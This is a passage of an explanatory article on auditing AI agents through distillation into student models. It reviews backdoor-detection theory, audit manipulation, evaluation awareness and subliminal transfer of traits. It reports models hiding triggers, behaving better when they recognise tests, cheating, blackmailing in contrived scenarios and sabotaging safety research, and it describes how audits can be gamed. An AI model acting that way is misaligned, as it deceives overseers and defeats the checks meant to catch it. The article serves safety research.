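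With ε at one in 100,000, the proof uses samples of about 20,000 inputs, and the defender loses with probability at most about 15dε, where d is the VC dimension. For the payments trees with 12 questions from a list of 100, d is at most about 110, so the defender loses less than 2% of the time. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, the guarantee requires a trigger far rarer than one input in a million. Rarer triggers are harder to find by sampling but easier to catch in this game, because a simple rule has to be contorted to make an exception for so few inputs.

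The company could therefore make use of a student's failure to learn the trigger. It could leave the agent in charge, train several students on separate samples of the agent's decisions, and hold any payment where most of the students disagree with the agent. The theorem would cover this method only if the agent belonged to a class of rules simple enough to learn. If the students reached only 98% fidelity and made similar mistakes, the company would have to check about four ordinary payments per task.

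#### What an efficient defender can do

The strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient version exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. They also proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for the class of all moderately sized circuits, which covers nearly any program of practical length. The attacker can scramble the backdoored program so that no efficient algorithm can tell where its answer has changed. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce that construction, but it could well produce a network that is hard to read in a looser sense.

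Decision trees are much easier to defend, at least when every combination of yes-or-no facts is equally likely. The defender only has to count the questions on the input's path. Suppose the clean tree has 12 questions and ε is one in 100,000. A random input follows a path of nine or more questions at most 2.5% of the time. The clean and backdoored trees disagree on the trigger, so they also disagree on every input that matches it on all the facts checked along its two paths. Together those paths must check at least 17 facts, because with fewer the trees would disagree more often than ε allows. If the clean tree's path to the trigger has eight questions or fewer, the backdoored tree's path must have at least nine. The defender can therefore reject any input whose path has nine or more questions, and will err at most 2.5% of the time whether the tree is clean or backdoored.

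Auditors could use a similar check on a student tree that is too large to read. A copied trigger in such a tree would probably be at the end of an unusually long path. In real payments, some combinations of facts are more likely than others, so the percentages wouldn't apply.

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when it sees signs that it is in training and stops when they are missing. They identify the random trigger as the flaw in the analogy, because a deceptively aligned model's trigger would arise from its design and training. They also find it unsatisfying to rely on learning as a defence when learning caused the problem.

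They have more hope for defences that examine how the model computes its answer. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by an ARC researcher, describes a plan to estimate from a network's weights how often it would fail catastrophically, without having to see a failure in a sample. To get round scrambling, ARC would watch the training process and record structure as it forms. It has a working estimator for the average output of simple networks under idealised inputs. Work on detecting when a model reaches a good-looking answer for the wrong reason is mostly on hold, because nobody has yet turned that idea into a precise mathematical conjecture.

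### Safe distillation with an untrusted helper

Unlike ARC's game, Alek Westover's *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI* gives the defender access to the correct behaviour and help from a powerful AI that may be lying. The correct behaviour, g, is the behaviour people want, such as the decisions of a careful human reviewer.

1. Nature picks g from a class G, and picks a trigger x* uniformly at random from all possible inputs. People know neither.
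2. The AI supplies a program, f, that is meant to copy g.
3. People test f. They can read it, query g and question the AI.
4. The program goes into use, and people can no longer query g. For each input, they decide whether to flag it, with a little help from the AI.

To win, people must flag x* whenever f gets it wrong. They must also flag only a small share of inputs when the copy is faithful and the AI is honest, since otherwise they could win by flagging everything.

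Westover proved that people with limited computing power can win with high probability whenever the rules in G have reasonably short descriptions and run efficiently. Such rules include the circuits that no efficient defender can protect in ARC's game. In this setting, the AI does the hard computation and has to prove its results by methods that people can check.

The strategy starts by collecting g's answers on random inputs. Let S be the set of all rules in G that match every answer. For the class of payments trees, about 80,000 answers give a 95% chance that every rule in S agrees with g on at least 99.9% of inputs. Then, on at least 99.6% of inputs, at least three-quarters of S gives g's answer. When a new input x* arrives, people ask the AI to prove that a large share of S agrees with f on x*. If f is wrong on x*, and x* is among the 99.6%, at most a quarter of S agrees with f, so the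 AI can't give the proof and people flag the input.

The random trigger matters as much here as in ARC's game, because an AI that could choose x* would look for one among the other 0.4% of inputs. A uniform draw is also less realistic than ARC's version, in which the attacker chooses the source of inputs, because nearly all random strings of text are gibberish, unlike a fraudulent invoice. Westover lists the choice of trigger among the problems to solve, along with the AI's involvement in every decision and the extreme amount of computation that its proofs require. The number of answers needed from g could also be enormous. By the same calculation, a rule that takes a billion bits to describe would need about 700 billion answers.

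The payments company's largest obstacle is that g has to be trustworthy. The agent can't serve as g, because the auditors doubt its behaviour. The company could use Westover's approach to build a program that copies its human reviewers, with the agent as the untrusted helper, but it would need a great many decisions from those reviewers.

### Audits that the other side can anticipate

Related work on audits of online platforms considers a company that changes its model after seeing the auditors' questions. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024), the company can switch to any model of a declared type, as long as the new model gives the same answers to the questions already asked.

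Suppose the auditors want to know whether the agent approves domestic suppliers' payments more often than foreign suppliers'. The gap between the two approval rates can be anything from −1 to 1. If the auditors have queried 10% of all possible requests from each group, and the agent could be replaced by any rule, the gap could still change by up to 1.8 without contradicting the answers they received. This limit depends only on how many requests they queried from each group, not on which ones. Godinot and colleagues concluded that no querying strategy can beat random sampling in this situation. They proved a similar result for models that can memorise arbitrary answers and still perform well elsewhere, as large networks often can.

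In experiments with 500 configurations of four kinds of model, room for manipulation grew with a model's capacity to fit arbitrary answers. Linear models left little room on the larger datasets, but some tree-based models left almost as much as possible. A promise to deploy "a decision tree" therefore gives an auditor little assurance, so the company should commit to one particular tree.

A company can also leave its model unchanged and alter only the answers it gives auditors. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what turned up. In an audit with 400 queries split evenly between two groups, a provider can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing just two answers.

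Their remedy is to have the provider answer a much larger set of queries. A cryptographic method lets the auditors retrieve the answers to a random subset without revealing which ones they took. The auditors also include "canaries", queries whose true answers they already know, for example from the public service. With 2,000 candidate queries and the same 400 in the audit, by their formula the provider can pass with 95% probability by changing about 220 answers. If the audit includes five canaries and the provider has an 80% chance of failing to recognise each one, the chance of catching it rises from 2% to 37%. The chance could be lower if the provider accepts a greater risk of failing and changes fewer answers.

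In simulations on real datasets, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detection. But on a dataset where one group made up 8% of cases, the chance remained very small even with 50 canaries.

An agent that recognises tests could alter its answers in the same way even if no one at the company wanted it to. Hiding the subset wouldn't help if the agent treated all 2,000 queries as a test. Canaries could still help, because they compare the agent's answers under audit with its answers in ordinary use.

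### Whether leading models recognise tests and act on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use and asked which were which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored higher than its predecessors.

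This measures what models can do when asked. During a task, they may not consider whether they are being tested, or may notice and carry on as usual. The evidence on whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which the compliance rates of only five of 25 models changed by more than one percentage point depending on whether the models seemed to be under observation. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), altering a model's internal awareness of tests changes its behaviour on safety tests, but the size and direction of the change vary between models. Adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Researchers have also shown that some models can evade evaluations, for instance by deliberately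 underperforming.

Anthropic's assessments from 2026 suggest that the issue is growing. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely separate tests from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. It also found that Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested and did not always put it into words. An auditor who looks for remarks about tests only in the written reasoning would therefore miss some of this awareness. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) described cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised a web-search test and decrypted its answers.

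The system card for Mythos 5.2 measures more directly whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour. Investigators examined the model's internal states during automated audits, and a judge scored whether this awareness had shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that it had in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that the card hardly estimates how much the choices changed, or whether they changed for the better. Auditors would need to know both to correct for the effect.

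In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt models to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the older Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The cue was also far more obvious than anything an auditor would deliberately include.

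If the result holds, a student trained on the labelled attempts would learn to cheat about 7% of the time, while its teacher cheats about 34% of the time on the unlabelled task. More labelled attempts would make the estimate more precise without moving it towards 34%. Some evaluators already treat a model's awareness of being tested as a reason to withhold a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

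### Demonstrations shaped for the student

Besides making itself look good, a teacher that shapes its demonstrations could leave out a skill so that auditors underestimate it, or behave in a way that gives the student a bad habit. Developers may have ways to get related effects other than rewriting reasoning traces. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) treats the ease of learning from a teacher as something a developer can adjust. These are methods that people use, and they don't show that a model would shape its demonstrations on its own initiative.

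It is hard to tell from the student alone whether the demonstrations were shaped. Zhan and colleagues note that distillation can also fail unpredictably, so a student may be weak even if they weren't. The auditors can train one student on demonstrations made for them and another on records from before anyone planned an audit. If these two students differ more than two students trained on different halves of the same records do, the agent or its developer may have treated the demonstrations differently.

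### Copying from ordinary use

The simplest remedy for test recognition is to use records of the agent's real work instead of staging a test. These records show what the agent did when its decisions had consequences. However, an agent that knows the company keeps records might behave well all the time for that reason. This would benefit the company while it kept records, but the audit would be a poor guide to how the agent would act if the company stopped.

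The auditors may still need queries to correct the student's mistakes. They can take these queries from real traffic and change them as little as possible. The more of a query's history the student has written, the less the query resembles the agent's normal work. In a study of test recognition, Li and colleagues found that models' judgements depended partly on which model had written the transcript, even after the researchers replaced the last nine messages. The queries that teach the student most about recovering from mistakes may therefore also be the easiest to recognise.

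The earlier check on queries, which replays recorded situations and compares the answers, can also measure test recognition if the recordings include fraudulent payments. Suppose the agent approves 1% of these payments in ordinary work but none under audit. In 3,000 recorded cases, it would have approved about 30, and it would approve none of them on replay. If it misbehaves on only one payment in 100,000, the comparison needs as large a sample as any other search for a rare trigger.

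### Running the student instead

If the company replaces the agent with the tree, the agent's response to a rare trigger or its ability to recognise tests may do no harm. A tree that never saw the trigger in training has no branch for it. A tree trained on the agent's best behaviour will follow that behaviour in real use, unless one of its branches depends on whether it is being tested. The agent's concealment therefore makes the tree worse evidence about the agent, but can make it a better replacement.

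Shaped demonstrations are more dangerous to a company that runs the student, because they are meant to influence the student. If the student is a small tree, auditors can read every branch and remove a bad one, whatever the agent intended. They can't do this if the student is a language model, as in Redwood Research's proposal. Such a student might acquire a trigger from its training data, a possibility researchers have tested in experiments. It might also learn to recognise the tests that developers would rely on to decide whether to trust it.

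## What the student inherits unseen, and what that reveals

A student model can pick up a trait from its teacher even when nobody can see that trait in the training data. This is mainly a danger when the student is a neural network. A decision tree for payments shares no weights with the agent, and auditors can read whatever it has learned in its branches. But if the company's student is a second language model, it could be harmful even if its training data look harmless.

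### Subliminal learning

The best-known example comes from Alex Cloud and colleagues, who in 2025 named the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated their experiment in four steps:

1. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They threw away every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000.
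3. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on these answers. This student never saw the instruction about the animal.
4. They put 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" to the student, 100 times each.

When the animal was a wolf, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% after. Cloud's group also found that students can inherit misalignment from a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or written reasoning. So if the payments agent favours one supplier, a student built on the same model might inherit the favouritism even if all of that supplier's requests were deleted from the training data.

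The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a training method that takes little compute because it leaves a model's original weights alone and learns a small correction to them, whose "rank" limits how complex it can be. A love of cats passed on best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64, but neither passed on when the researchers trained all the weights. To show the trait, the student also had to see the same standing instruction in the test as in training. With a blank instruction in the test, the wolf student mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. An auditor who tests a student under unfamiliar instructions could therefore miss a trait it shows in normal use.

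These limits may not apply everywhere. Cloud's group reliably found subliminal learning in models they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works.

#### Why the starting model matters

Subliminal learning is most reliable when student and teacher start from the same model. Cloud's group helped explain why by proving that one small enough training step on the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about (as summarised by Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*).

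A short calculation gives the idea. Let θ₀ be the weights from which both models start, and θ₀ + d the teacher's weights, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On the training inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about Jd, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each weight. The student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. This changes its weights by

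s = η JᵀJd

where η is the step size. To see whether the step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by d:

s · d = η |Jd|²

A square is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves closer whenever the trait has any first-order effect on the outputs, even if those outputs are lists of numbers. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different, the two factors no longer form a square, and the step could move the student toward the teacher or away from it.

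The theorem covers only a single step, and moving slightly towards the teacher may change nothing noticeable, so it doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire a particular trait. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the pull towards the trait in language models is real but weak. The simplest training algorithm failed to pass the trait on because a few weights with very large gradients drowned out the signal. The trait did pass to the student with Adam, a common algorithm that scales the step for each weight separately.

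#### What carries the trait

Blank and colleagues traced most of the effect to a steering vector, a fixed set of values that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Telling the teacher to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding such a vector. The vector makes the teacher talk about cats, but it also changes which numbers the teacher generates, in ways that mean nothing to a reader. A student from the same starting model can best reproduce those choices by learning a similar vector, which also makes the student love cats.

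They tested this account by intervening on both models. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student. Undoing the matching change inside a trained student removed more than half of the inherited behaviour. The account also predicts which traits will pass on. For four of the 16 animals, the vector never made the original Qwen model name the animal, and none of those four preferences transferred. A vector from one model also did little to help predict another model's numbers, which fits the need for the teacher and student to share a starting point.

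*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a finding that the signal in the data lies mostly in rare "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Ignoring these tokens in training removes most of the transfer. But an overseer can find them only by comparing teachers with known traits, which is little help against an unknown trait. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples, a number that a developer distilling a capable model would easily exceed.

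### How much misalignment passes on

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened two teacher models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, by different amounts. They trained student models on the teachers' answers to harmless prompts, then gave teachers and students 100 harmful requests. They calculated a transfer ratio by dividing the student's increase in unsafe answers by the teacher's own increase. The student's increase was measured against a student of the unaltered teacher.

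| Teacher's unsafe answers | Student's unsafe answers | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5: 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5: 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5: 92% | 60% | 0.61 |
| Llama-2: 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Llama-2: 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Llama-2: 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

When the teachers were unaltered, 6% of the Qwen students' answers and 2% of the Llama students' answers were unsafe. The Llama results are a concern for anyone who treats a clean student as evidence that its teacher is safe, because a Llama teacher that complied with 45% of harmful requests produced a student that complied with only 5%. In a test of 100 requests, 5% is hard to distinguish from the 2% for students of unaltered teachers.

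The training method also matters. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, then used them to teach students on harmless prompts. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the teachers gave coherent but misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. The students' rates were as follows.

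| What the student learned from | Broad mixture of prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's written answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Its own answers, scored by the teacher | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| The teacher's full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The middle row is on-policy distillation, in which the student never trains on text the teacher wrote. Query-based correction therefore doesn't prevent covert transfer. When the prompts were broad, it passed on more misalignment here than recordings did. Removing the 15% to 20% of the student's own answers that looked bad made no difference.

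Maths problems passed on much less misalignment, although each round of training included more than six times as many of them. The prompts affected how much misalignment the student inherited, and the teacher determined where it showed up. Askin and colleagues showed this using one model misaligned as a medical tutor and another misaligned on sports summaries. With the medical model as teacher, the student was misaligned about 52% of the time, even though the sports model had written the answers on which the teacher gave its probabilities. When the two models swapped roles, the rate was 13%.

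An aligned teacher could reverse the damage by the same route, bringing misaligned students almost back to their original level of alignment. This is encouraging for a developer who has a trusted teacher, but these students had become misaligned only recently and through narrow training. Both studies also used forms of LoRA, so the effects may be weaker if a developer trains all the weights.

Agents can pass on unsafe habits too. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that students became less safe after learning from trajectories that a filter had cleaned. The remaining trajectories had shorter plans than an ordinary model's, about 9 to 14 words instead of 65. But their actions were, if anything, less consequential, so a student that copied only what was visible should have become more cautious. The paper suggests that there "may be nothing to localize",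 because a student that moves close to its teacher can share behaviour that does not appear in the text.

### Blackmail and date confusion in Gemini

A June 2026 study suggests that unwanted traits also survive filtering for more ordinary reasons. A team at Google DeepMind investigated why removing bad examples from training data so often fails to remove the bad behaviour, using three habits of Gemini 3 Flash: blackmail in contrived tests, disbelief that the year is 2026, and expressions of distress.

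Their method compares the training pipeline with that of Olmo 3, an open model without these habits, by swapping parts between the two. The team took 10,000 of Olmo's training prompts and trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on different sets of answers to them. The student blackmailed and doubted the date when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when trained on Olmo's own answers. Since only the answers differed, they must have caused both behaviors. Distress, however, fell when the prompts changed, and hardly depended on where the answers came from.

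The team then looked for the answers that mattered most. For date confusion they picked prompts that mention dates, and for blackmail prompts that involve role play, each about 5% to 10% of the total. They tried three changes:

- **Gemini's answers on those prompts only, and Olmo's on the rest.** The habit appeared.
- **Olmo's answers on those prompts only, and Gemini's on the rest.** The habit did not appear.
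- **Those prompts deleted, and Gemini's answers on the rest.** The habit remained almost as strong as before.

With the examples deleted, the student responded to the situations they covered using what it had learned from Gemini's other answers. Olmo's answers taught it a different response. The team thinks Gemini blackmails in these tests because it readily takes on the role a scenario offers. If so, a filter for blackmail alone would have missed the examples that taught the student to do it.

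An open replication obtained similar results with models from different companies. Its teacher, a Gemma model, blackmailed in nearly every test, and training on its answers raised a Nemotron student's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the role-play prompts, which were 4% of all prompts, left the rate at 26%. Replacing the answers to those prompts with answers from a model that rarely blackmails reduced it to 9%. In another test, a small Llama model went from denying 1% of documented facts that the Chinese government censors to denying about 35% after learning from a Qwen teacher. Only four of the 20,000 training examples touched on such subjects.

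That last result seems to contradict the CTGT study described earlier, in which American models learned financial reasoning from DeepSeek without becoming more censored. The prompts may explain the difference. CTGT taught one narrow skill, whereas the replication used a broad mixture of prompts, and Askin and colleagues found that narrow prompts transfer less.

#### Is this subliminal learning?

The Google DeepMind team reads its results as evidence against the subliminal mechanism, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. The students also didn't copy their teachers uniformly. They were less confused about dates but blackmailed more often than their teachers.

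The argument from different starting weights has become weaker. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts were broad, as Olmo's are. The role-play results still favour an ordinary explanation, since the examples that matter have a visible, though not obvious, connection to blackmail. Whichever explanation is right, an overseer who wants a clean replacement may not be able to remove a trait by removing the examples that show it.

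### What stays behind

Some traits are much harder to pass on. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, which they did more than 99% of the time. Students trained on the teachers' written answers, with no triggered examples, refused only 1.7% of triggered requests on average, slightly less than models with no such training.

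Students trained on the teachers' probabilities refused 20.5% of the time on average. The highest rate, 85.5%, occurred with a trigger made of three words common in the training prompts: "name", "difference" and "many". A written answer shows only the tokens the teacher chose, but the probabilities can also contain faint traces of a habit. An auditor with black-box access is therefore much less likely to copy a trigger than one who can see the probabilities.

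The same researchers found that knowledge of test questions did pass through written answers, even through lists of numbers. But the evidence is uneven, and most of the results come from a single training run. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, one student scored 29.8% after learning from number lists written by a teacher that had seen the questions, and 28.3% after learning from one that hadn't, a difference of three questions. On ARC-Challenge, an easier science test, the gap was almost nine percentage points.

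#### A copied trigger can change

If the training data do contain triggered examples, the student may learn a different rule from the teacher's. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained teachers from three model families to refuse any request containing the string "tq". They trained a smaller student from each teacher on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which included the trigger, then compared refusals on "tq" with refusals on six other two-letter strings.

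| Model family and trigger position | Teacher: "tq" | Teacher: other strings | Student: "tq" | Student: other strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random position | 96% | 51% | 16% | 19% |
| Gemma, random position | 100% | 14% | 79% | 26% |
| Llama, at the end | 100% | 71% | 97% | 6% |

The Qwen student didn't learn the trigger. The Gemma student learned it but also refused more often on the wrong strings, while the Llama student learned a much more precise rule than its teacher's. An auditor who inferred the teacher's trigger from the student would be wrong in all three cases.

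Testing with the trigger only in the middle of requests can also make students look much safer than their teachers. Some Gemma teachers were trained with "tq" only at the end of requests but also reacted to it in the middle 44% to 89% of the time. Their students reacted to it in the middle only 10% to 14% of the time, but refused at least 85% of the time when it came at the end.

Sumit and colleagues also trained students without a teacher, using answers written by people and the same 150 triggered examples. Llama and Gemma students learned the end-of-request trigger almost as well this way. A trigger in the student therefore doesn't prove the teacher has one, because an outsider may have planted it in the prompts and answers. When the data contained no triggered prompts, no student in any family learned to single out "tq".

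#### Abilities that the teacher suppresses

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* shows that a student's starting weights also determine whether it keeps hidden abilities. The researchers trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained two students to imitate the English-only model, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both came to behave almost exactly like their teacher. When the researchers later trained both students on Korean, the one that started from the bilingual model's weights recovered the language quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the English-only model.

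The same was true when the teacher was the bilingual model after it had been trained to suppress its Korean. A student with random starting weights copied the English but not the hidden Korean. Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation, so as a compromise the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights with random noise and repairing them by distillation. More noise removes the ability more thoroughly but makes the repair take longer. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model trained from scratch on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. On a more realistic test with a two-billion-parameter model, general knowledge scores fell by about 5%.

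### Opposite choices for the two uses

If a flaw in the teacher transfers to the student, the student is a worse replacement, but auditors may be able to discover the flaw by examining it. If the flaw doesn't transfer, the company gets a better replacement, but auditors can't see from it what was wrong with the teacher. The experiments suggest how an overseer could make transfer more or less likely.

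| Choice | For a cleaner replacement | For better evidence about the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Student's starting weights | Random, or from a different model family | The teacher's own starting model |
| Material to learn from | Written answers | Full probabilities |
| Prompts | Only the tasks the student will do | A broad mixture |
| Answers where the teacher is suspect | Replaced with a trusted model's answers | Kept |

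None of these choices guarantees the result. Blackmail and censorship passed between model families in the open replication, and even students trained on probabilities often failed to learn the trigger.

Greenblatt's plan to build a safer replacement conflicts with the first row because it starts the student from the teacher's original base model, and subliminal learning is most reliable when the two share a base model. Starting from a different model would reduce this risk but take more computation.

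### Students as detectors

An overseer can also use distillation to find out which examples teach a bad habit, or whether the teacher has a habit nobody has thought to test for.

#### Questioning a half-trained student

In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt considers a scheming teacher that sabotages safety research too subtly for people to notice. At the start of training, the student is honest but too weak to understand the sabotage. By the end, it understands the sabotage well enough to imitate it, but may have become a schemer that would lie about it. Greenblatt expects that at some point in between, the student will understand what is wrong with a trajectory and still be willing to tell the auditors, who would pause training to ask.

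Developers could try to lengthen this period. They could put the most suspicious trajectories last, so that the student is already capable when it trains on them. They could train the student to be honest, especially about things it didn't understand until it trained on them. They could also question the student in a format very different from that of the trajectories, so that it is less likely to answer as the teacher would.

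The idea is untested, and it assumes that serious misalignment comes only from bad trajectories. If a trait passes to the student through number lists or other harmless text, there is no bad trajectory for the student to point out. The student might also repeat what it thinks a person would believe about a trajectory.

False alarms could be a burden. Suppose 50 of 100,000 trajectories contain sabotage, and the student flags 80% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. People would have to read about 1,040 trajectories to find 40 bad ones. That may be worth the effort, because a trajectory that people can recognise as sabotage is far more convincing than the student's report, which Greenblatt doubts would persuade sceptics on its own. The developers could also remove the bad trajectories people find and distil again.

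#### Retraining with some of the answers swapped

Greenblatt looks for the cause of a behaviour by leaving out some of the data, but this method can give the wrong answer. In the Gemini study, deleting the role-play prompts hardly affected blackmail, so a deletion test would have wrongly ruled them out as a cause. Swapping the answers showed that these examples had taught the behaviour.

If a language-model student of the payments agent favoured one supplier, the auditors could pick a group of requests, such as all those in a foreign currency, and train two new students. One would learn from trusted reviewers' decisions on that group and the agent's decisions on the rest, and the other would learn from the reverse. If only the student trained on the agent's decisions for that group favours the supplier, those decisions are the source of the favouritism.

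The auditors have to guess which groups to try, and the right one may not resemble the habit. The substitute answers also need to come from an equally capable source. The Google DeepMind team notes that Olmo probably doesn't blackmail because it isn't capable enough, and it almost never recognised the opportunity. Swapping in a weak model's answers could therefore remove a skill the habit depends on and make the disposition appear to be gone.

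#### Comparing several students' weights

Egan and colleagues look for traits that nobody has named. They have one teacher produce data for several unrelated tasks, then train a separate copy of its base model on each task's data. The copies learn different skills depending on the task, but a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change them all in much the same way.

Let Δ̄ be the average change in the weights, and S the covariance matrix, which measures how much the changes vary between tasks. The method estimates the trait's direction as

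u = S⁻¹Δ̄ / |S⁻¹Δ̄|

This favours consistent changes over merely large ones. Suppose the trait changes the weights by 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while a skill changes them by 10 units, with a standard deviation of 5. If the two vary independently, the formula divides each average by its variance, which gives 100 for the trait and 0.4 for the skill.

The auditors then exaggerate the change in this direction and see what the model talks about. In tests with animal preferences, the model mentioned the preferred animal when answering unrelated questions. Removing the direction suppressed the preference and barely affected performance on the tasks.

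The method always produces some direction, so the auditors still have to judge whether it represents a trait. It can also miss a trait that appears in only some of the tasks. Egan and colleagues consider this mostly harmless, because the student wouldn't reliably inherit such a trait, but their reasoning is less reassuring when the teacher sabotages only safety research. The method also assumes that the trait doesn't help with the tasks. This is doubtful for reward hacking, since cheating can help a model pass a programming test.

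### False alarms and misses

A student can have a bad trait that its teacher lacks. The trait may come from the student's starting model or from the training prompts. Auditors can check for this with control students, one that learns from a trusted teacher on the same prompts and one that has no teacher. They should then test the suspect teacher for the trait directly.

A student can inherit something from its teacher and still mislead an auditor about which trait the teacher has. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a student could pick up a colour similar to its teacher's favourite more strongly than the favourite itself. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* adds that experiments with teachers that love an animal can't show whether the student acquires the preference or only a preoccupation with the animal. If a student of the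 payments agent keeps mentioning a certain supplier, the agent might favour that supplier or distrust it.

Misses are probably more common. The test may use the wrong instructions or put a trigger in the wrong place. The teacher's fault may be too mild to get past the student's own safety training, as with Llama-2, or the student may lack the skill to express the trait. In the open replication, a small Llama student of the blackmailing Gemma teacher blackmailed in only about 3% of tests, probably because it was too small to follow the scenario coherently. A Qwen student engaged with the scenario but blackmailed in at most 1% of tests, and the reason is unclear.

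What an auditor can conclude about the teacher depends on how often the student misses a fault the teacher has and how often it shows one the teacher lacks. Suppose the auditors put the chance that the teacher has a certain fault at 20%. They expect a student to show the fault half the time if the teacher has it, and 5% of the time if the teacher doesn't. If the student shows the fault, the chance that the teacher has it rises to 71%. If the student doesn't show it, the chance falls only to 12%. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured such rates for serious misalignment in a leading model.

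### How the removal of misalignment can fail

Greenblatt lists three ways in which a student could remain misaligned even though the distillation preserved the teacher's skills.

- **The filter misses subtle bad trajectories.** They may be ordinary bad behaviour, such as reward hacks that are hard to spot, or data that a scheming teacher has deliberately poisoned. The student may copy the behaviour directly, or the bad examples may lead to worse behaviour elsewhere, perhaps only on rare occasions.
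- **The trajectories are harmless but reveal too much about the teacher.** Their exact wording and choices may contain enough information for training to rebuild a similar internal structure, with similar misalignment. Greenblatt considered this plausible, and the experiments on subliminal learning now support it for simple preferences and for misalignment that researchers had induced on purpose.
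- **The cause of the misalignment lies outside the data.** Training any sufficiently capable model to perform well might tend to produce a schemer.

Developers have some defences against bad or revealing trajectories, such as swapping answers instead of deleting them or starting the student from a different model. If capable models become schemers whatever they train on, better data won't help, and Greenblatt calls that case "basically hopeless". The experiments described here can't show how likely this case is, because in most of them researchers deliberately gave the teacher its trait, and none involved a model that had become a schemer through ordinary training.
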